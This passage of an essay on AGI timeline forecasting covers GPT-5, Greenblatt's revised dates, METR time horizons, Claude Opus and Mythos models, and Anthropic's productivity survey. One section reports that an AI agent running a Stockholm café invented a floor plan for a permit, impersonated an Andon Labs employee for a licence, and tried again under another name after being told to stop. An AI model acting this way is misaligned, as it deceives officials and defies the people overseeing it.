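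The critics had also changed the basis of comparison. When GPT-4 appeared, people compared it with much older technology, and even GPT-3 was almost three years old. In 2025 they compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, and with rival models from the same summer. The Center for AI Safety argued that GPT-4 was the better comparison and that GPT-5 looked like a step change beside it.

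Wildeford thought GPT-5 was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, called it a solid step on the trend line and saw no clear barrier to further progress. But he wrote that it left arguments for an exponential takeoff in ability "very strained".

On the rate of progress, these replies are more convincing than the plateau argument. If progress had stopped after o3, GPT-5 should have scored about the same, but it scored higher on both standard measures. Rovatsos's point about the router does not explain the gain. Epoch tested GPT-5's reasoning model on its high setting, and Josh You commented in the thread *tdko's Shortform* that he believed the router existed only in ChatGPT. One release could not rule out a plateau that was just beginning, but by late November Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0 on the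 ECI, four points above GPT-5.

The critics had a stronger case about the kind of progress. Wildeford himself warned that benchmarks mostly consist of the checkable tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. In his experience, GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer. So the scores could stay on trend while the models improved much more slowly at other work. That would be a reason to forecast later dates, but it would not mean that AI had stalled. Marcus forecast at the time that AGI would take about 8 to 15 years.

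The idea of a plateau also spread in Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete said the idea had affected policy, citing the government's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. Mowshowitz worried about the same misconception but doubted that GPT-5 had caused such decisions, because the officials had already favored such policies.

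### Greenblatt's later dates

Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast to later dates, although he did not think AI had reached a plateau. He gave his reasons on 20 August 2025 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He was forecasting when AI would be capable of fully automating AI research and development. His probabilities for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 imply the following.

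| When full automation becomes possible | His view at the start of 2025 | His view in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The strength of evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Greenblatt's probability of full automation being possible before 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, so his odds fell from 0.33 (0.25/0.75) to 0.18 (0.15/0.85), a factor of about 1.9. He was therefore treating the evidence as about 1.9 times more likely if full automation would not be possible by then than if it would. That is fairly weak evidence, since a ratio of 10 would have cut his 25% to about 3%.

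His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, an odds ratio of about 1.2. Half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 went to the four years after. 2025 disappointed him compared with the fastest progress he had thought plausible, but he also took it as evidence that fairly fast progress would continue rather than level off soon after GPT-4.

#### How he got to the early 2030s

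Greenblatt estimated from METR's chart that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He suspected that o3 had caused a one-off jump and that progress since then had been closer to the historical rate. He assumed a doubling every 170 days for the next two years or so. At that rate, he expected the 50% horizon to grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to two weeks of full-time work (80 hours), about five doublings, by around the start of 2028.

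He was more interested in when AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, since he thought AI research might start to speed up substantially at that point. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 400 times as long, or between eight and nine doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that would take four years, until about August 2029.

This date is sensitive to the inputs. METR's interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, and using either end instead of 25 minutes moves the date by up to about nine months. The doubling time matters about as much. The wait would be just over three years if the horizon doubled every 135 days, and about five years if it doubled every 210 days.

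Even then, automating research would take longer, because benchmark tasks are tidier than a research engineer's job. Greenblatt's median for the time between month-long tasks and fully automated research engineering was around two years, which already allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Automating the rest of AI research might then take between three months and a year and a half. Adding these periods to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Adding central guesses doesn't exactly give a median, but the result fits his 45% chance by the start of 2033.

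Full automation before 2029 would need much faster progress. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He thought AI was unlikely to go from there to full automation within another year. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route contributes less than 12.5%, and some of his 15% must come from elsewhere. It could come from a breakthrough large enough to break the trend, which he thought most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now required.

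Greenblatt expected later dates than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that each doubling would be easier than the last, making the average doubling time half of Greenblatt's 170 days. Greenblatt put this at 10% to 15%, partly because a constant doubling time still fitted METR's data well. He also expected a longer gap between AI completing month-long benchmark tasks and automating research engineering. GPT-5 could do little to settle either question, since no model was close to completing month-long tasks.

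#### How much of the change came from GPT-5

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public while it developed better models. Greenblatt answered that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year.

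His evidence supports this answer. At the start of the year, he took seriously the case for very fast progress in 2025. He wrote that if that case had been right, the best models might have had a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was less than a third of that. Companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but none of this produced a very large jump. OpenAI's reasons for making GPT-5 cheap cannot explain why no competitor had made that jump either.

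Wildeford kept his median for AGI at 2033 and said that GPT-5 was no reason to expect slower progress, but he took it as strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning would bring extremely rapid gains. These views are compatible if he had never thought such gains very likely, because removing a small chance of very early AGI barely moves the median. Greenblatt had thought them more likely, so the evidence against them changed his forecast more.

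### Whether a modest release speeds up the race

One commenter on the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post argued that the launch would bring AGI sooner, although it had led many people to expect it later. OpenAI's merely iterative update would encourage more companies to compete for the lead, the commenter wrote, and investors would put in much more money if the winner was still uncertain. The commenter cited xAI, which had gone from nothing to a leading model in about two years; Nvidia, which had begun to release larger open models; and Meta, which was spending $29 billion on data centres and paying huge sums for top researchers. Another commenter added that companies would also try more new methods if the current one seemed to be reaching its limits.

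This is right only if the launch caused more investment than disappointed investors held back. The money would also have to speed up development of the best models. If chips and good researchers are scarce, new competitors may mostly bid up chip prices and researchers' salaries and repeat each other's work.

The commenter's examples do not show that GPT-5 caused anything, because the companies had started before August. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and Meta had been making expensive offers to researchers since early summer. Rivals also already had evidence that OpenAI could be beaten. Epoch's data in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* show that Claude 3 Opus took the top place on the ECI from GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 in November, but Google would have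 struggled to plan, train and test a model like that in three months.

Spending was also already very high. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate that investment in data centres contributed as much to US economic growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending did. The article treats the disappointment over GPT-5 as one of several warning signs of a bubble, which would mean less money for AI if it burst. Lambert, too, thought that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic might find it harder to raise money on the promise of AGI. According to Mowshowitz, the stock market barely reacted to the launch, so there is no clear sign of an effect in either direction.

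GPT-4, the best-known earlier case, is also evidence against the commenter's theory. Venture capital spending on AI rose by 80% in the year after its release, according to The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* This is only one case, and ChatGPT's popularity probably explains much of the increase, but it suggests that a spectacular model attracts at least as much money as a modest one.

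The growth in competition and investment that the commenter described was visible before GPT-5 launched, so a forecaster who thought that growth would bring AGI sooner should already have included it in their forecast. GPT-5 may still have changed some company's plans in a way nobody has reported.

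## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: small version numbers that brought forecasts forward

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Both looked like modest improvements, judging by their names and most of their benchmark scores. But during December many programmers decided that AI agents (models that use tools to work through many steps on their own) had become good enough to rely on. By April the AI Futures Project had brought its forecasts for automated coding forward by about a year and a half.

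### Ordinary on one scale, ahead on another

Neither model took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model 152, one point behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives its successor 156, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 157 in February, a score GPT-5.2 had already reached. On the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% in September, Opus 4.5 scored 77%, and Opus 4.6 scored 79%.

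METR's time horizons rose much more. METR changed its task suite between the two releases, in January 2026, so results from the two suites need separate columns. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
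| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 11 h 59 min (5 h to 66 h) |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new benchmark* reported on 20 February. The figure in the table includes METR's statistical correction of 3 March, but the two older models' figures on the newer suite predate it. Human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

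The 80% horizon hardly changed at first. On the original suite, it was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, compared with 25 for GPT-5 and 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI had released a few days before Opus 4.5. On the newer suite, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

### How a small improvement can make agents worth using

Wiblin attributes the change in December to the models becoming less likely to make a mistake at each step. An agent working on a program reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the results, and one bad step can ruin everything after it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent cannot repair mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% therefore raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

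If an agent completes each step with probability p, the longest chain it completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or 69 steps at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this horizon. If developers cut the error rate by the same proportion every few months, the horizon grows exponentially even if no single release is a breakthrough.

The break comes from how users decide whether to delegate. Suppose a task would take a programmer four hours, and writing instructions for an agent and checking its work takes two. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task anyway. With a 37% chance of success, delegating takes about 4.5 hours on average (2 + 0.63 × 4), so the programmer is better off working without the agent. With a 61% chance, it takes about 3.6 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could try an agent in October, sensibly give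 up on it, and then in December start using one for every task of that size.

Direct evidence on errors per step is scarce. One early customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported 50% to 75% fewer errors when the model called tools or built software. The low end of that range matches the improvement in the example, but Anthropic chose the quotation for a launch announcement, and the customer didn't give a starting error rate.

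Opus 4.5 was also much cheaper than the previous Opus, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Heavier subscribers could now use roughly as much Opus as they could previously use of the smaller Sonnet. Some of them probably noticed several months of progress at once, because they had rarely used Anthropic's best model before.

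METR's results do not fit the simple error model very well. In that model, the 50% horizon is always about three times the 80% horizon, and halving the error rate doubles both. Opus 4.5's ratio on the original suite was nearly eleven, and its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. METR, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, attributed this to the model doing unusually well on longer tasks. A commenter there worked out that it had succeeded at about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks but only a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, most of which were about cybersecurity.

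Some of the misfit may come from METR's curve. A few odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. So the published 80% figures may understate the improvement in reliability. The error model is still too simple, since agents can fix some of their mistakes, and they fail some tasks every time they try.

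### Karpathy's two statements

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known example of this change of mind. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was at least a decade away and that the industry was pretending its models were amazing when "it's slop" (Fortune, 2025). He called agents "cognitively lacking" (Coacci, 2025) and thought the problems would take about ten years to fix. On 26 December he wrote that it was as if somebody had handed round a "powerful alien tool" without a manual. *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (Weichart, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 16 million views. Two months later he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026).

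The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that by an agent Karpathy had meant something like an employee or an intern. In December he was writing about a programming tool. A person can believe that such a tool has transformed programming and also that an AI employee is ten years away, so it would be a mistake to read the post as a new AGI forecast. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he credited both OpenAI's Codex and Claude, which makes it hard to attribute the change to one release.

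Wiblin's own change of mind is more useful to a forecaster, because he explained what he had got wrong. He spent late 2025 preparing a video on why people expected AGI later, and has since said it might be the worst-timed thing he ever published. That autumn, prominent guests on Patel's podcast argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually from experience as people do, or got some other major new design. More data, computation and reinforcement learning were then enough to make agents useful for programming, even though, as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on any of those supposed obstacles.

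This is evidence against the view that agents needed a new kind of design before they could do substantial programming. A forecaster who had put AGI in the 2040s because of continual learning should now wonder whether it matters less than she thought for other work too. Someone who had been extrapolating the ECI had much less to learn, because the index had continued at its usual pace. The new information was about how much ability an agent needs before people find it useful.

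### The April 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project published *Q1 2026 timelines update* on 2 April. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 timelines update* lists four main causes:

1. METR had replaced its task suite.
2. METR had measured more models, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.
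3. Both forecasters now thought that the time horizon was doubling faster. Their earlier median was 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.
4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The third cause partly follows from the first two, and the forecasters did not publish how much each contributed. Based on a rough calculation, the faster doubling time probably accounts for most of Kokotajlo's revision. If a working year is 2,000 hours, getting from an 80% horizon of 70 minutes to one of three years takes 12.3 doublings, which is 68 months at 5.5 months each and 49 months at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and brings the wait down to 43 months. The faster doubling therefore shortens the wait by about 19 months and the lower requirement by about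 6, or by 16 and 9 if the changes are made in the opposite order. His actual median is earlier than this calculation implies, partly because he also thinks the doublings themselves may speed up.

The new task suite alone could explain much of that faster doubling time. On the original suite, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days (5.4 months). A week before Opus 4.6 came out, METR published an estimate of 131 days (4.3 months) for the same trend on the new suite. These figures are very close to the forecasters' old and new medians. The trend became steeper mostly because METR now rated old models lower and recent ones higher. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by much more.

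None of those models had changed, but METR had a better estimate of how fast AI had been improving all along. That is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it isn't news about Opus 4.5 or 4.6. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks.

The new models contributed to the earlier forecasts by continuing the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo had been giving substantial weight to slower rates, and each model that kept up the fast pace made those rates less plausible.

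Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess. Trying a model with a known horizon is one of the few ways to improve a guess about the horizon that AC would need. If Opus 4.6 can take over more of a programmer's work than he expected from a model with its horizon, he was right to lower the requirement. But he may have counted the same evidence twice, because Opus 4.6's long horizon had already made the trend look faster. If he was impressed by the same ability that METR had measured, he should not also have lowered the requirement. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update does not mention a lower requirement for him.

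Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 4.6 was more restrained, claiming in its risk report that February that the model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. A survey that small is weak evidence, but the respondents used the model for the kind of work the AC forecast covers.

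The forecasters also mentioned three pieces of evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Events had been moving at roughly 65% of the speed in their *AI 2027* scenario, which would put AC in 2028. Some company researchers the forecasters respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did, though the forecasters gave this little weight. The revenue is the most useful check of the three because customers were paying for real work, not METR's tasks.

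### Whether a 170-day doubling time was too slow

After GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt assumed that the 50% horizon would double every 170 days for about two years. The two Opus models were an early test of this, and the result depends heavily on which figures one uses.

Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5. If time horizons double every 170 days, as Greenblatt assumed, GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer suite would grow to 5 hours 34 minutes by then. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, so the model that convinced so many programmers was almost exactly where Greenblatt's assumption put it. People could not see this in December because they had only the original suite. On that suite, the same assumption gives about 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5 looked well ahead at 4 hours 49 minutes.

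Opus 4.6 came out 182 days after GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 214 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every 170 days, as Greenblatt assumed, Opus 4.6 would have reached 214 × 2^(182/170), or about 450 minutes (7.5 hours). METR measured 719 minutes (about 12 hours), which implies a doubling every 104 days. This slightly understates the pace, because METR's correction applies to the Opus 4.6 figure but not the GPT-5 one. Using the uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 makes the two consistent and gives a doubling every 90 days. Either way, the horizon doubled much faster than Greenblatt assumed.

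Opus 4.6's horizon depends heavily on a handful of tasks. When METR left out tasks with public descriptions, the model's horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from METR's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally very good at this kind of optimisation problem.

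METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy. It calculates that about 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. With that much noise, it has probably overestimated the length of most of the tasks at the top of the range. One adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but leaves those of models from before Opus 4.5 almost unchanged. METR stresses that it is very unsure about the adjustment, and that the true effect could be anything from nothing to a 60% reduction.

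Both alternative figures are close to the 7.5 hours that Greenblatt's assumption predicted. This doesn't show that the assumption was right, since there is no good reason to discard genuine successes on RE-Bench, but it does mean that Opus 4.6 alone could not rule out 170 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* criticizes the whole chart on similar grounds, because it shows a clear trend over several years but cannot distinguish between models released within months of each other.

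A sensible response was to move part of the way, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. Their new doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months (about 120 and 135 days) fall between Greenblatt's assumption of 170 days and the pace that Opus 4.6 implied. Even a partial move adds up over many doublings. Shortening the doubling time from 170 to 130 days in Greenblatt's calculation brings the date for month-long tasks at 80% reliability forward by eleven months, to September 2028.

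### Messy work

Sceptics could accept all these measurements and still doubt that they were good evidence about AGI. METR describes its tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", so companies can train models directly on similar work. Wiblin points out that companies also had strong reasons to concentrate on coding, which sells well and would help them automate their own research. METR found that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically.

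Opus 4.5 scored higher on Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers than any human candidate ever had. It did so within the two-hour limit, but needed a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. Anthropic said the test does not cover collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

The clearest evidence on messy work comes from businesses that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has let AI models run. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and dealt with Swedish officials. It also missed ordering deadlines, which left the café without coffee or food on some days, and bought 120 eggs although the café cannot cook them. It invented a floor plan to get an outdoor seating permit. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried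 again under a different employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

A shop in San Francisco, run by an agent based on Claude, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The agent managed daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. Wiblin described these businesses in July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6 came out, so the problem was still present after the winter's excitement about agents.

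The losses themselves prove little, since most new cafés fail under human owners too and nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are better evidence because a competent manager would have avoided most of them.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. They were still far behind a good human player, who the designers think could make more than $60,000, but the tenfold gain shows that progress on this benchmark had not stalled.

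Results on office tasks depend on how much of the job the test includes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 190 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of separate, well-defined tasks in fields such as finance and law. On the usual formula, graders would prefer Opus 4.6's work about three times in four. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, gives models about a month's work with thousands of disorganised files and stakeholders who want different things. On that test, Claude Fable 5, a later and stronger Anthropic model, met all the requirements of a task only about 3% of the time.

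Models are clearly improving at messy work, but Wiblin thinks nobody can yet say whether the gap between their performance on messy and clean tasks is narrowing or widening, because the two kinds of test have no common unit. This uncertainty matters much less for the AC forecast, which is about software engineering, than for forecasts of AI that can do every kind of office work. Lifland and Kokotajlo nevertheless made their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, roughly the same change as for AC. That is reasonable if automated coders would quickly help researchers solve whatever problems remain. But if messy work needs years of experience that companies cannot generate with faster coding, the two Opus models were a reason to expect AC sooner and a longer wait between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

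## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump followed by ordinary progress

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to help secure important systems. Most forecasters could not try it, so they relied on what Anthropic and a few outside testers published. One of Anthropic's charts seemed to show progress speeding up sharply. Forecasters first had a chance to check this in June, with Anthropic's next large model.

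### The first measurements

The chart appeared in Anthropic's system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. It shows scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's best models had followed a nearly straight line for two years, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

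Anthropic measured the change by splitting the trend at an earlier model and comparing the slopes before and after. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it split the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on LessWrong, gives the slopes behind these ratios. With the split at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later period then covers only two months, so a single unusual score has a large effect on the slope.

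The number of months the model was ahead of trend is a steadier measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, which makes the model about five months early. Wiblin reads the chart as showing six months of progress in three months, which would make it three months early.

Anthropic warned that the score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks behind it were hard enough for the model. The error bars come from recalculating the index many times, each time with a different random 80% of the benchmarks, so they do not account for the possibility that the benchmarks as a whole favour Anthropic's models. The company also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

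METR's time horizon estimate showed no clear jump. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February, and at a doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 17 hours by 7 April. But METR could not measure reliably above 16 hours, so it might have missed a large jump.

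Two people had published predictions of Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR's result. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared earlier models' capability scores with their time horizons and forecast about 16 hours. The LessWrong analysis converted Anthropic's steepest slope into extra doublings and got 87 hours. METR's result weakly favours the lower forecast.

### Three explanations

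The most alarming possibility was a lasting acceleration, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The LessWrong analysis worked through this scenario, although its writer thought Mythos Preview was more likely an outlier. If the horizon doubled every month from 87 hours, it would exceed five years of full-time work after seven months. With a one-month doubling time, the AI Futures Project's model predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in about January 2027.

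Anthropic denied that AI had caused the jump. The people responsible for the advances it could identify told it in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check this properly. It also argued that any AI contribution would have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt thought this argument was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

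Wiblin preferred a second explanation, that Anthropic had pretrained a much larger model sooner than expected from past growth in model size. Larger models generally perform better, so this would produce a jump, after which progress would continue at its old pace. However, the model's size is a rumour, as Wiblin cites only "word on the street" for the claim that Mythos Preview has about five times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the previous Opus models. Anthropic's account of human research advances is compatible with a larger model but does not confirm one.

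Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which he considered a broader measure than METR's. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam, who had used Claude to convert the AECI score to Epoch's public scale. The LessWrong writer had not checked the conversion but noticed that at least one older model's score did not match the public figure.

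Marcus could be right about the industry even if the jump at Anthropic was real. One company can jump above its own earlier trend without changing the steady rise Epoch AI found in the best public score, especially if it was slightly behind its competitors, as Anthropic was with Opus 4.6.

The explanations led to different predictions for Anthropic's next large model. The table uses the AECI and assumes the actual gap of 63 days between releases.

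| Explanation | Expected score compared with Mythos Preview | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | 5 to 12 points higher | Further above it |
| One-off gain from a larger model | 2 to 3 points higher | Just as far above it |
| Mythos Preview's score was a fluke | 3 to 4 points lower | Back on it |

The last row covers only one version of Marcus's view. If Anthropic's benchmarks consistently favoured its newest models, the next one would also appear above trend.

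Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend. Mythos had probably come too late to help much with Opus 4.7, so this result is weak evidence for some readers' view that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research. The result fits the larger-model explanation better, since a model of the older, smaller class should stay near the old trend.

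### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 for approved cybersecurity work and Claude Fable 5 for general use. Both are the same underlying model, so they count as only one new data point for forecasters. Anthropic's system card reports AECI scores of 161.3 for this model and 158.9 for Mythos Preview, both on the same recalculated scale. A gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is a rate of about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace.

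Anthropic described its old trend as "simply shifted up" by the jump at Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had started a cycle in which each model greatly sped up the development of the next, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend.

Other tests also suggested a modest improvement. METR ran the new model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the improvement on cybersecurity benchmarks as modest.

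The two AECI scores are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, however. Their 95% intervals run from 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. If the errors were independent, the change could range from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8. The errors are probably correlated because both scores use many of the same benchmarks, so the true range may be narrower.

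That is enough to count against the steepest slope in the April system card, which implied a gain of nearly 12 points. It is weak evidence against the gentler slope of 28.8 points a year, which implied a gain of 5 points for Mythos 5, inside the range. Over such a short period, the gains predicted by the two main explanations differed by only 2 or 3 points, less than the uncertainty in either model's score.

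Release dates add more uncertainty, because a company may announce a model well after finishing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March staff poll about Mythos Preview, so employees were using the model before its April announcement. If Mythos Preview was ready a month before its announcement and Mythos 5 was ready only at its own, the real gap between them was three months rather than two, and progress was a third slower than it looked.

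Mythos Preview also had little time to affect its successor. An AI system that makes researchers faster helps first with experiments, which may not improve a model until several months later. A forecaster who had feared a lasting acceleration could reasonably have become only a little less worried in June. Wiblin wrote that nobody should be especially shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR included unreleased models and found that Anthropic's progress had sped up after all.

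### Whether staff were four times as productive

The April system card also reported a survey in which Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The average answer was about four times. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience.

Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which first gives the claim a precise meaning. AI makes Anthropic's technical staff four times as fast if Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one where it had no AI help but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. That work includes thinking, meetings and writing as well as coding.

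He tentatively said that if he had believed this, his median for the Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. His median for a later milestone, which he calls AI R&D parity, would have moved from five years away to about 2.5.

He thought it very unlikely, though. He roughly estimated that AI made staff 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It seemed to him that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. When a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned whether any evidence would convince him, he replied that he also talked to Anthropic staff and used the model himself.

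The question's wording could explain much of the difference. A programmer might need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, but without AI she would have chosen different work. She might have skipped a chart or a minor tool that was only worth making because Claude could make it in minutes. Adding staff is also less useful than making existing staff faster, because new people have to coordinate with everyone else. Someone could answer "four times" with any of these comparisons in mind.

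Anthropic later gave more details about the poll that support his doubts. It was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People chose from fixed options after seeing an example of a 1.25-fold gain, and the question covered only their main projects. Anthropic said quick answers to such a question were unlikely to be reliable. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

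#### From faster staff to faster progress

Even staff who are four times as fast do not make AI improve four times as fast, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt uses a simple formula for this:

speed of AI research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times as fast the staff work, and C is how many times as much computation they have for experiments. With L at 4 and C unchanged, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and that bigger training runs produce the rest. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). By the same calculation, his own estimate of 1.55 for L makes progress only about 18% faster.

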